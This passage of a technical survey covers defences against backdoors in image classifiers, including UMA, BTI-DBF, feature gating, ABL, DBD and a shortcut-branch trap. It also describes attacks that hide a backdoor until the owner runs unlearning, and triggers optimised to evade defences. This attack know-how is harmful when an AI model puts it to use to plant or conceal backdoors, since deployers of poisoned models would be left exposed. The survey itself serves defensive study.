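where $X_k$ holds clean images of class $k$, $X_o$ holds clean images of the other classes, and $f'$ is the altered model. The first term makes images of class $k$ look no more like class $k$ than any other image does. Because it aims at $l_k$ and not at the lowest possible score, it has a built-in end point. The second term keeps the other classes working, and the third keeps their scores close to the original ones, with $\beta$ usually set to 1 divided by the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues also freeze the first 40 to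 50% of the layers, on the grounds that clean and triggered images share simple features such as edges.

These safeguards matter because, when UMA tests the true target class, it unlearns the same kind of images whose unlearning weakened the trigger feature in the toy model. The third term works against this damage by holding the target score steady on all other images.

After the ablation, UMA searches for a mask and a pattern that turn images from the other classes into class $k$. It raises the penalty on mask size when the success rate is above 90% and lowers it when the rate is below 60%. (This follows the paper's equation, but the text beside it swaps the two directions.) UMA repeats both steps for every class.

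The last step filters out any remaining adversarial patterns. Zhao and colleagues train a rough clean model from scratch on the test data, which takes less than 5% of the original training time. This helps because adversarial patterns tend to work on other models too, whereas a trigger works only on a model that has the backdoor. UMA flags a class if its pattern is unusually small and effective for the model being tested but succeeds on less than 30% of images in the rough clean model.

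The evaluation of UMA covered 1,700 models, including 1,000 from a 2022 competition whose organisers had trained the backdoored half to stay close to clean models. On those 1,000, UMA reached an average AUROC of 91%. AUROC is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Neural Cleanse reached 71.8%, ABS with Ex-Ray 52.2% and K-Arm 50%. K-Arm did not flag any models, so UMA's lead over it is weak evidence of how well UMA works.

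The other 700 models, on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, covered five attacks: a large patch, a mixture of features from existing classes, a reflection, an image filter and a change in the image's frequencies. The average AUROC was 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on the traffic signs. Scanning a CIFAR-10 model took 195 seconds, compared with 800 seconds for Neural Cleanse, though the time grows with the number of classes.

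The most useful evidence about the ablation itself comes from switching parts of UMA off on the CIFAR-10 models:

| Version of UMA | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.4% | 14.8% | 91.2% |
| Without the filter | 24% | 7.6% | 89.6% |
| Without the filter or the ablation | 24% | 45.2% | 65.6% |

Removing the ablation multiplied the number of missed backdoors by six and left the number of false alarms unchanged. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the ablation's benefit comes from suppressing the clean features. The ablation did not help with the image-filter backdoor, which was already easy to find. The AUROC for that attack was 96% without the ablation and 94% with it.

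### What each method needs and may damage

| Method | Data | What it changes | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFT | Clean images, with or without correct labels | All weights | Dormant backdoor neurons that the network reuses to learn the new labels |
| Pruning | Clean images, plus triggered ones for the published criterion | Deletes the most active units | Backdoors that rely on those units |
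| AWP | Labelled clean images | Scale and shift in BatchNorm layers, within a bound | Backdoor features that share a channel with clean ones |
| UMA | Labelled clean images of every class, enough to train a rough clean model | Later layers, for one class at a time | Backdoor features close to those of the target class |

CFT is the only one of these methods that could run on unlabelled trusted images, though without labels the defender can't check how far accuracy has fallen. UMA needs the most data. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, twenty times the usual defence data, and it is uncertain how well the filter would work with a model trained on 500.

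AWP looks like the strongest alternative to CUL, since it came second on average exposure score, needs the same data and makes fewer updates. However, the inventors of CUL made this comparison and chose the settings for all the techniques. UMA is hard to compare with either because Zhao and colleagues judge their ablation by how well it helps detection, and it is designed to leave most of the clean function intact.

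### Newer methods, and attacks that exploit unlearning

Two later defences alter the weights to isolate the backdoor and leave the clean function alone. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) fine-tunes the backdoored model on triggered data, takes the resulting shift in the weights as the direction of the backdoor, and subtracts it from the original weights. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the defender holds a few examples with the true trigger. That is a reasonable assumption after someone has discovered an attack, but exposure is meant to work without such examples.

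*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) works from clean data and trains only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Once it has identified a target class, it reconstructs a trigger, stamps it on clean images and trains the adapter to give these images their true labels. It erases more when the detection is more confident. If the reconstructed trigger is too diffuse, the method falls back on fine-tuning with clean images. The original weights never change, so a mistake is easy to undo.

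Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a backdoor that stays hidden after training and becomes active when the model's owner, at the attacker's request, unlearns clean samples from any class except the target class. This agrees with the toy model, in which ascent on such images could strengthen the trigger feature. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the attacker adds camouflage samples that suppress the backdoor during training, then asks the owner to unlearn a few of them. In tests on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class ImageNet subset, this attack succeeded less often than the comparison backdoors before unlearning and more often afterwards.

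This is a serious threat to anyone who deploys the unlearned model. It could help with exposure, because a backdoor that grows stronger as the clean function fades is easier to see. But it also means that a high ASR in an exposed model may not have been there at the start, so the defender should record the model's behaviour both before and after unlearning.

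## Can features be separated without changing the model's weights?

Clean unlearning and its alternatives all change the model's weights, which may weaken or strengthen the backdoor. A defender can instead leave the weights alone and separate the activations that carry the evidence the model uses on clean images from the rest, which may include its response to the trigger.

In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use this separation to reconstruct the trigger (trigger inversion), with a method they call BTI-DBF. In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) instead tries to cancel the trigger's effect on the activations while the model is in use.

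### Finding the clean features first

Most older inversion methods start from the backdoor, searching for a trigger once per class, as Neural Cleanse does. They also require an assumption about how the attacker combines the trigger with the image, so a method that looks for a pasted pattern may poorly reconstruct a trigger that warps the image. Xu and colleagues start from the clean features instead, as clean unlearning does, because the defender has labelled clean images but no triggered ones.

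They cut the network in two. The convolutional layers $S_a$ turn an image into features, and the fully connected layers $S_b$ turn the features into class scores. A feature mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every feature, and the defender fits it to the defence data $D_d$:

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)\in D_d}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot m),y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)\Big].$$

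The first term rewards a mask if the features it selects are enough to classify the image correctly, and the second rewards it if the remaining features give the wrong answer. Like clean unlearning, the second term raises the loss on clean images, but only the mask changes. Because the features are fixed and the mask is bounded, the loss cannot grow without limit and needs no cap.

Dormant features are grouped with the backdoor features by default. The gradient for each mask entry is proportional to the value of its feature, so if a feature is zero on every clean image, its entry keeps its starting value. The published algorithm starts every entry at 0, which counts as "not clean". If the entries started at 1, dormant backdoor features would stay grouped with the clean ones.

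However, a feature with a low mask value doesn't necessarily belong to a backdoor. Clean classification may not need it, and clean models have unneeded features too.

### From the mask to a trigger

With the mask fixed, Xu and colleagues train a generator $G_\theta$, a network that takes a clean image and returns an altered one. It should change the remaining features as much as possible and the clean features as little as possible:

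$$\min_\theta \sum_{x\in D_d}\Big(\big\|(S_a(x)-S_a(G_\theta(x)))\odot m\big\|-\big\|(S_a(x)-S_a(G_\theta(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|\Big),$$

subject to $\|x-G_\theta(x)\|\le\tau$, with $\tau=0.3$. When an altered image strays further than $\tau$ from the original, the training step only pulls it back.

This objective doesn't include a target label, so one search covers all classes. The defender then finds the label by feeding the altered images to the model and taking the most common prediction. Inversion took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a third of the time taken by the fastest older method in the comparison and less than a twentieth of the time taken by Unicorn, which also works in feature space.

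The defender can use the recovered trigger to unlearn the backdoor or to clean inputs. For unlearning, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean images and their altered versions, both with the correct labels, and penalizes any difference between their features. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. For input cleaning, the defender leaves the model unchanged and trains a second generator to reverse the first generator's changes. Its output should get the correct label and stay close to the original image in both features and pixels, whether or not the input carried a trigger. Every input then passes through this second generator before it reaches the model.

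Xu and colleagues tested six attacks on a ResNet-18, including LC, which keeps the original labels, IAD, whose trigger depends on the input, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image. The defender had 5% of the training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), five times the usual amount. In the table, "target found" is the share of 50 trials in which the inversion led to the correct target label.

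| Attack | Target found, best of five older methods | Target found, BTI-DBF without mask | Target found, BTI-DBF | ASR after unlearning | ASR after input cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 68% | 100% | 1.36% | 1.23% |
| Blended | 100% | 42% | 100% | 7.92% | 1.00% |
| WaNet | 86% | 24% | 100% | 0.94% | 1.60% |
| IAD | 24% | 22% | 100% | 1.22% | 3.73% |
| LC | 100% | 58% | 100% | 4.51% | 1.11% |
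| BppAttack | 34% | 44% | 98% | 5.02% | 2.52% |

The version without the mask is the best evidence for the separation itself. With every mask entry set to 0, the generator searches for whatever changes the features most, which is usually something other than the backdoor. Against BppAttack, unlearning without the mask left an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.44%.

But one inversion is often not enough, so Xu and colleagues alternate between inversion and repair for five rounds. With a single round, the attack success rate after unlearning was 21.54% for BadNets and 42.31% for BppAttack. On CIFAR-10, unlearning lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points, and input cleaning lowered it by 2.5 to 5.4.

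Later tests by other groups were less favourable. *REFINE* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets trigger but not the Blended one, and so cleaned Blended images poorly. When BTI-DBF was tested against the dense pattern in *Checkerboard* (2026), the altered images were spread almost evenly over the classes and did not reveal the target class. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) fits the same kind of mask to a range of attacks and reports that WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, three of the six in the table, leave prominent backdoor features, while several newer attacks leave much fainter ones.

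### Projecting out a trigger direction

A mask treats each feature separately, but a trigger may shift many features at once in fixed proportions. It is then natural to remove a direction in feature space. Yu tests this under favourable conditions, with clean and triggered versions of the same 5,000 training images. The features come from the last layer before the class scores, which has 512 features in a ResNet-18.

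Subtracting the clean features $H_c$ from the triggered features $H_t$ gives a matrix $D = H_t - H_c$ with one row per pair. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction $u_1$ that accounts for most of the squared length of these rows, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first $k$ directions, as the columns of a matrix $U$, span the trigger subspace. The projection

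$$h \mapsto h-\alpha\,UU^\top h$$

shrinks the part of a feature vector $h$ that lies in this subspace, or deletes it if $\alpha = 1$.

Yu tried nine values of $k$ and six of $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10 models with four different backdoors. Deleting one direction completely was the best setting for all four, but it worked well only against BadNets, where the ASR fell to 13.9%. The ASR was still 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blended and 94.1% for SIG.

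The projection captured the trigger's direction, but it failed because genuine images of the target class get their high scores from nearly the same direction. The model computes the score of class $c$ as $W_c\cdot h+b_c$, and the cosine of the angle between $u_1$ and the target class's weight vector $W_t$ was between 0.93 and 0.97. This alignment makes sense, because a trigger has to raise the target score and the most direct way to do so is to move the features along $W_t$.

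### The collinearity problem in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two features and two classes. The first feature is the score for "plane", the target label, and the second is the score for "dog", so $W_t=(1,0)$. Let the trigger direction be $u=(0.96,\,0.28)$, a unit vector whose cosine with $W_t$ is 0.96, and let the trigger add $5u=(4.8,\,1.4)$ to the features. The cosine is typical of Yu's measurements, but the other numbers are made up.

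| Image | Features | Part along $u$ | Plane minus dog, before | Plane minus dog, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | (0.5, 3.0) | 1.32 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| The same dog with the trigger | (5.3, 4.4) | 6.32 | +0.9 | −3.4 |
| Genuine plane | (6.0, 2.0) | 6.32 | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| A dog whose trigger also suppresses the dog feature | (6.0, 1.0) | 6.04 | +5.0 | +0.9 |

The triggered dog and the genuine plane have equal components along $u$, so no threshold on that component can tell them apart. Projection makes the model classify the dog correctly, but it also makes the model classify the plane as a dog.

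In the last row, the projection fails to remove the backdoor because it lowers the plane score by 5.8 but also lowers the dog score by 1.7, a net change of 4.1 against a margin of 5.0. Yu's general condition is that the prediction leaves the target label only if the drop in the target score plus the rise in the best other score exceeds the original margin. The average margin left over ranged from −0.67 for BadNets to +0.75 for SIG, and had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of predictions that changed. This close fit is expected because, for a single image, the condition restates what it means for the prediction to change. Checking the condition also requires triggered images, so it can explain a failure, but a defender without such images can't use it to predict one.

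Averaged over the four attacks in Yu's measurements, projection left an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.5% and reduced accuracy on genuine target-class images from 96.9% to 76.5%. LEACE, which erases a concept from the features with the smallest possible linear edit, kept target-class accuracy at 99.6% but left the ASR at 99.2%.

### Flagging and resetting unusual features

Yu's alternative uses one rule to detect triggered inputs and another to correct them. To detect them, it measures how unusual a feature vector is compared with clean ones. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

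$$s(h)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the clean features and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which clean features vary little.

Suppose half the clean images in the toy example are dogs and half are planes, scattered around the two clean points in the table with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature. The genuine plane then has a score of 1.0 and the triggered dog has a score of 20. Strong evidence for a plane and strong evidence for a dog are each common among clean images, but they rarely occur together.

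If the score exceeds a threshold, the gate replaces the features with

$$(1-\beta)\,h+\beta M_n,$$

where $M_n$ is the average feature vector of clean images outside the target class. Yu estimates $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $M_n$ from 2,000 clean images and sets the threshold so that about 10% of clean images exceed it.

In the main experiments $\beta$ is 1, so every flagged image gets the same features, $M_n$, and the same label. The reset stops the attacker from getting the target label, but it doesn't recover the right one. When Yu applied the reset to every image, clean accuracy was 9.8%, about what a model scores if it always gives the same answer. In effect, the method is a detector that returns a fixed label for flagged images, where another system might refuse to answer.

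The gate detected most of the attacks well. It flagged 92.6% of triggered images on average, and the ASR fell from 99.5% to 7.1%. WaNet, with an ASR of 27.7%, accounted for nearly all of the remaining attack success. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%. The best of four methods that repair the weights left an average ASR of 33.0%, with a clean accuracy of 94.1%.

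That comparison excludes RNP because RNP ran on only half of the models. On those, clean accuracy fell to about 10% while the BadNets ASR stayed at 100%. One would expect these figures from an exposed model before pruning, so the test may have measured RNP at the wrong stage.

The gate's statistics need only clean data, but the full design needs more than the clean data Yu says is enough once the gate is deployed. Yu used triggered validation images to choose the amount of clean data, the threshold level and $\beta$ from 64 combinations. The defender also needs the target label to compute $M_n$, and would have to get it from a method such as BTI-DBF.

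The chosen settings carried over to six of eight network types. On a VGG16, the gate flagged 10.1% of triggered images, hardly more than the 10% of clean images it flags by design, and the attack success rate stayed at 89.1%.

An attacker who prepares for the method can also defeat the reset. Yu trained models to keep triggered features close to the centre of the clean ones. The gate still flagged 96.9% of triggered images, but the ASR was 99.6% after the reset. With $\beta=1$, the models must have assigned $M_n$ itself to the target label. A defender can check for this in advance by running one prediction on $M_n$.

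When Yu replaced flagged features with zeros in the ordinary backdoored models, the ASR was 99.8%, so a vector with no evidence for any class also got the target label. This fits the claim that exposed models default to the target label once their clean features are gone, but Yu gives no figure for clean models.

### Intervening in earlier layers

The collinearity may be specific to the last layer, by which point the network has already converted the trigger into evidence for the target class. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) subtract the average difference between triggered and clean activations at one of five depths, and measure how often the model then gives the true label. The table shows results for four of their seven attacks on a CIFAR-10 model.

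| Attack | Clean accuracy | True label after correction at the best depth | True label after correction at the last depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.84% | 91.66% (second of five) | 78.64% |
| Blended | 93.57% | 92.97% (first) | 50.55% |
| WaNet | 91.19% | 89.69% (third) | 59.96% |
| InputAware | 91.28% | 88.13% (last) | 88.13% |

For three of these attacks, a correction earlier in the network recovers the original label far more often than a late one, but the best depth depends on the attack. Ahlers and colleagues used 100 pairs with known triggers to find these directions. Without pairs, their method needs a stream of inputs that another detector has flagged. After ten flagged inputs, it recovered the true label for 64% to 86% of triggered images on the same model.

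Finding the trigger seems to work better at later layers. When Xu and colleagues ran BTI-DBF on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, it identified the target label for WaNet in 100% of trials, compared with 20% when they ran it on the 11th layer. The best layers for exposing and cancelling a backdoor may therefore differ.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found that projection can work when it covers the whole network. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, and each of its layers adds its output to a running representation of every patch. Karayalçin and colleagues removed one trigger direction $\hat r$ from every weight matrix that writes to this representation:

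$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\hat r^\top W.$$

Across 33 models, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%. Subtracting the direction from the activations at a single layer recovered the true label for at most 53.8% of triggered images, compared with 64.7% after the weight edit. The edit changes the weights, but projecting each layer's output in the same way would have nearly the same effect. Unlike Yu's projection, it acts at every layer and in a different kind of network. It also requires full knowledge of the trigger, and Karayalçin and colleagues present it as an analysis tool, not a defence.

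### What stays in the model

A defender who changes only activations or inputs can undo a mistake by switching the correction off. But the backdoor remains in the weights, so it works again if someone copies the model without the gate or the cleaning generator. Any triggered input that the gate misses can also still activate it.

While the model is in use, Yu's gate also flags about one clean image in ten, and input cleaning runs a second network on every image. BTI-DBF's unlearning variant avoids both problems by fine-tuning the model to remove the backdoor, but this changes the weights. The first inversion leaves the original model unchanged, so the defender can inspect the recovered trigger before deciding whether to alter the model.

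## Can the backdoor be kept apart while the model is being trained?

Someone who trains a model on a suspect dataset can act before a backdoor forms, even without knowing which samples are poisoned. They can sort the samples, hide the labels or steer the backdoor into a separate part of the network.

### Isolating what the network learns first

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the method of Li and colleagues (2021), uses the fact that the loss falls faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. Picking out low-loss images after a few epochs is unreliable, because many clean images also reach a low loss as training goes on. ABL therefore holds the clean images back. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it minimises

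$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell\big],\qquad \gamma=0.5,$$

where $D$ is the whole training set and $\ell$ is the loss on one sample. Above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up, so clean images hover around 0.5, where the model gives their label a probability of about 61%. Poisoned images fall through the threshold. They probably stay below it for the reason that clean unlearning starts slowly: gradient ascent hardly moves a model that is already very confident.

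ABL then takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as the isolated set $\hat D_b$, leaves the rest in $\hat D_c$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat D_c}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat D_b}[\ell].$$

The second term is the reverse of clean unlearning. It applies gradient ascent to triggered images to unlearn the backdoor function. Defenders can also use it on exposed models.

On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%, ABL isolates 500 images and leaves at least 4,500 poisoned ones in the training set. This can still work because both terms in the formula are averages. The 4,500 poisoned images make up only 9% of the 49,500 in the first term, while the isolated images, if all are poisoned, make up the whole of the second. Unlearning the backdoor therefore has about eleven times the weight of learning it. At a poisoning rate of 70%, it has only 1.4 times the weight. In tests at that rate, the attack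 success rate (ASR) was only 5.02% for BadNets, but 62.28% for Blend and 69.36% for Dynamic.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual poisoning rates, ABL reduced the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%. It is known to be weak against backdoors that the network doesn't learn unusually fast. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) retested ABL at a poisoning rate of 5% and found an average ASR of 43.7% over eleven attacks. ABL stopped BadNets, but the ASR was still 81.2% for WaNet, and 99.6% and 100% for two "clean-image" attacks, which change only the labels.

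HARVEY, a defence in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), first splits the dataset in half by loss. It then trains a reference model over several rounds to make it increasingly specific to the backdoor, and uses that model to re-sort the data. The size of the isolated set isn't fixed in advance. The reference model resembles an exposed model, but HARVEY builds it from suspected poisoned samples instead of using trusted samples to suppress the clean function. HARVEY then trains the final model on the samples it has judged clean.

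### Learning features without labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, separate the trigger from the target label instead. In ordinary training, the network learns features and labels together, and can move all triggered images to one place in feature space and attach the target label to it. Their defence, DBD, prevents this in three stages:

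1. Train the feature layers on all the images without labels. The method they use, SimCLR, makes two heavily altered copies of each image and trains the network to give both copies similar features. The alterations also damage the trigger.
2. Freeze these layers and train only the classifier on top, now with the labels.
3. Keep the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss, remove the rest, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves.

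After the first stage, a dog image containing the trigger has features close to those of other dog images. Because it is labelled "plane", the classifier has trouble fitting it and its loss is high. The third stage therefore discards its label but still trains on the image. ABL treats low-loss samples as likely to be poisoned, whereas DBD treats high-loss samples that way.

On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 0.96% for BadNets, 1.73% for Blend and 0.39% for WaNet, and clean accuracy (CA) was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than without a defence. When Huang and colleagues learned the features with labels and kept everything else the same, the ASR for BadNets rose to 100%, so most of the protection comes from the first stage.

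Hiding labels should help less when the labels are correct. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so a poisoned image has a low loss and keeps its label. Huang and colleagues still reduced the ASR of one clean-label attack to 0.34%. In the 2025 retest, however, another attack of this kind kept an ASR of 98.3%, and SIG kept 97.5%. Blend, which does change labels, kept 100%, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured 1.73% at the same poisoning rate. The two studies used different networks and implementations, but neither paper explains such a large gap.

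### A branch that traps the backdoor

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Trapping and Removing (TR), a method that adds a small second branch to the network. TR trains both branches on all the data, without sorting it, so that the backdoor ends up in the small branch, and then deletes that branch.

The branch is a shortcut from the input to the classifier it shares with the main network. It has one convolution for each stage at which the main network halves the image's resolution, so the branch for a ResNet-18 has three. Each convolution has an attention map, which multiplies the activations at each position by a learned weight and can therefore emphasize a trigger.

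Zhu and colleagues tested whether such a shortcut attracts a backdoor by training a small network, WRN-16-1, with a two-layer shortcut and averaging the predictions of the shortcut and the main branch. In the first few epochs, the shortcut had a higher ASR and a lower CA than the main branch under all five attacks they tried. They also compared the size of the gradients reaching the two branches' class scores. The ratio started at about 1 and stayed there on clean images, but on poisoned images it rose within six epochs to over 20 for BadNets and over 1,000 for SIG.

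This head start doesn't last, because the main branch also learns the trigger if training simply continues. TR therefore needs additional ways to keep the branches apart.

### Weighting the two predictions

TR combines the main branch's prediction $P_o$ and the shortcut's prediction $P_h$ into $P=w_oP_o+w_hP_h$. The weights depend on entropy, $E(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero for a fully confident prediction and about 2.3 for a uniform guess among ten classes:

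$$w_o=\frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)},\qquad w_h=\frac{E(P_h)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)}.$$

The *less* certain branch gets more weight. The table shows this for one poisoned image early and late in training, using invented numbers. The last row shows how strongly the classification loss pushes up the main branch's score for the target label. With the weights treated as fixed, this is $w_o\,p_o(1-p_o)/P$, where $p_o$ is the main branch's probability for that label and $P$ is the combined probability.

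| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the shortcut | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy of the main branch | 1.9 | 0.002 |
| Weight of the shortcut, $w_h$ | 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05 | 0.1 / 0.102 = 0.98 |
| Weight of the main branch, $w_o$ | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Target label, according to the shortcut | 98% | 98% |
| Target label, according to the main branch | 20% | 0.001% |
| Target label, combined | 24% | 96% |
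| Push on the main branch | 0.64 | almost 0 |

In the early column, the weights make the main branch learn the trigger. Zhu and colleagues accept this because the shortcut also picks up some easy clean images at first, and the main branch has to learn those before they delete the shortcut. Other losses, described below, then drive the main branch away from the shortcut's prediction on poisoned images. The main branch becomes confident in a wrong class other than the target, its entropy falls below the shortcut's, and the weights reverse. In one example from a BadNets run, the shortcut predicted the target label with an entropy of 0.0001, while the main branch predicted class 8 with an entropy of about $2\times10^{-15}$.

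In tests against BadNets, the entropy rule gave a CA of 89.85% and an ASR of 0%. A fixed weight of 0.5 for each branch also gave an ASR of 0%, but CA was only 82.22%. Giving the main branch a fixed weight of 0.9 raised CA to 88.71% but also raised the ASR to 92.28%. Swapping the entropy rule's two formulas, so that the more certain branch gets more weight, gave an ASR of 0% and a CA of 88.78%. At least for this attack, the direction of the rule therefore matters much less than letting the weights vary.

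### Pushing the branches apart

TR trains the model for one epoch with only the classification loss, then adds four terms. $S_o(x)$ and $S_h(x)$ are the features from the main branch and the shortcut, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is cosine similarity.

- **Features:** minimise $\langle S_o(x),S_h(x)\rangle$. When features cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, the lowest possible value is zero, and the branches reach it only if they activate different features.
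- **Predictions:** maximise the distance between $P_o(x)$ and $P_h(x)$. Without this term, the shared classifier could map two different sets of features to the same label.
- **The other branch's past:** minimise $\langle S_o(x),c_h^y\rangle+\langle S_h(x),c_o^y\rangle$.
- **The shortcut's own past:** maximise $\langle S_h(x),c_h^y\rangle$.

The vectors $c_o^y$ and $c_h^y$ are prototypes, the average features that each branch gave to samples with label $y$ in the previous epoch. They are needed because the first two terms only require the branches to differ in the current epoch. If the shortcut misses a poisoned image in one epoch, the main branch could learn the target label for it and still satisfy both terms. The prototypes keep the shortcut close to what it learned before and keep the main branch away from it.

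The ablation on CIFAR-10 shows the ASR when one term is missing:

| Version | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | SIG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.33% | 1.06% | 0.00% | 0.48% |
| Without the feature term | 0.00% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 65.13% | 73.37% | 44.26% |
| Without the prediction term | 96.84% | 97.72% | 92.04% | 83.24% | 75.82% | 89.13% |
| Without the other branch's past | 99.69% | 0.00% | 83.64% | 66.72% | 0.00% | 50.01% |
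| Without the shortcut's own past | 0.00% | 0.00% | 83.84% | 83.67% | 80.94% | 49.69% |

(The paper gives the fourth average as 30.07%, but its five results average 50.01%.) WaNet and Dynamic defeat every incomplete version. Both attacks add altered images with correct labels to the training data, so the shortcut needs more epochs to learn a stable rule, which gives the main branch more time to learn it.

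Once the four terms take effect, the shortcut gives the target label to almost every image, clean or poisoned, and its CA falls to about 10%. This is the label consistency that the EBYD paper claims for exposed models. Zhu and colleagues discard the shortcut, but a trainer could first read the suspected target label from it. But the shortcut might also end up predicting a single class when there is no backdoor, as with clean unlearning.

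### How well trapping works

Zhu and colleagues tested TR on four datasets. The figures are averages over the attacks, without a defence and with TR. WRN-16-1 and ResNet-18 started from random weights, while the vision transformer had been trained on clean data before it was trained on the attacker's samples.

| Dataset | Network | Attacks | ASR without TR | ASR with TR | CA without TR | CA with TR |
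|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.54% | 0.44% | 94.50% | 93.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 5 | 96.18% | 0.01% | 75.22% | 74.36% |
| German traffic signs | WRN-16-1 | 7 | 91.29% | 0.07% | 96.90% | 96.14% |
| ImageNet-1k | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | BadNets only | 97.27% | 0.08% | 81.55% | 81.79% |

In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, the average ASR was 28.22% for ABL and 21.15% for DBD. The competing method with the closest ASR reached 1.50%, but its CA was 81.70%. Some of the figures for competing methods seem to be reused from earlier work, since the ABL results for BadNets on WRN-16-1 match those in the 2021 paper to the second decimal.

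The small drop in CA is uneven across classes. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1, average accuracy was about one percentage point lower than for a model trained on clean data, but accuracy on class 0, the target class, fell from 90.8% to 84.4%. One would expect this if the shortcut labels everything as class 0 and the losses push the main branch towards other answers.

The size of the shortcut is a more serious concern. On WRN-16-1, the ASR for WaNet was 1.33% with the two blocks that the design rule prescribes, but 81.71% with one block, 80.41% with three, and 81.41% with two blocks but no attention. Dynamic showed the same pattern, while BadNets and Blend were easy to trap at any size. A small shortcut fails to capture the trigger, and a large one makes such confident predictions that the weights keep sending poisoned images to the main branch. The design rule also worked on the other networks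 tested. But Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the shortcut when a new attack appears, and a trainer without triggered test images can't tell whether the adjustment helped.

They also tested three attackers who know the defence and use a substitute model to optimise nearly invisible triggers. The first attacker tries to keep the model uncertain about poisoned images, the second tries to stop a shortcut from learning them, and the third tries to give triggered images the same features as their clean originals. TR reduced the ASR from 99.99% to 0%, from 99.84% to 0.01% and from 80.84% to 1.90%, respectively. The second attack had worked on the substitute, where the shortcut's ASR was only 55.59%, but the shortcut in the newly trained network learned the poisoned images again. Huang and colleagues saw the same when they optimised a trigger against DBD, and the trigger's ASR fell from 99.70%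 to 1.02%.

Both papers attribute this to the fresh random weights, which make triggers fitted to one model less effective in another. An attacker could therefore pose a harder test by optimising one trigger against many substitute models with different starting weights, but neither paper tried this.

### Pretrained and randomly initialised networks

Many users fine-tune a pretrained model instead of training from scratch, so attackers often target a network that already works. Zhu and colleagues compared the two cases on a ResNet-18 with BadNets-poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They plotted the features with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data onto a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. The poisoned samples formed a cluster in a sparse, fairly isolated region in the network pretrained on ImageNet, but were mixed in with clean samples in the randomly initialised one.

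A plausible explanation is that the pretrained network already has the features for ordinary objects and only has to learn the trigger, while a new network learns both at once. If so, defenders could expect backdoor exposure to work better on fine-tuned models than on models trained from scratch, which most of its tests use.

However, the evidence for this is thin. It consists of one pair of t-SNE maps for one attack, with no numerical measure of separation, and such maps can change with their settings. Huang and colleagues made a t-SNE map for BadNets on CIFAR-10, also after ordinary supervised training, and found that the poisoned samples formed a separate cluster.

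Zhu and colleagues see further support in the vision transformers, where a shortcut of one block reduced the ASR to 2.69% and three blocks reduced it to 0.08%. But they tested the transformers only against BadNets, and the shortcut's size made no difference to BadNets in the network trained from scratch either. Testing WaNet or Dynamic on a pretrained network would be more informative. The only other fine-tuning test, on a VGG-16, also used simple fixed triggers, a white square and a black line. TR left ASRs of 0.01% and 0.14%, compared with 8.81% and 10.81% for a honeypot first designed for language models.

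### Sorting the data with an outside model

The 2025 paper that retested ABL and DBD proposes CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense (CGD). CLIP is a public model, trained on pairs of images and captions, that can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. It was not trained on the poisoned dataset, so it has not learned to label a dog image with the trigger as a plane.

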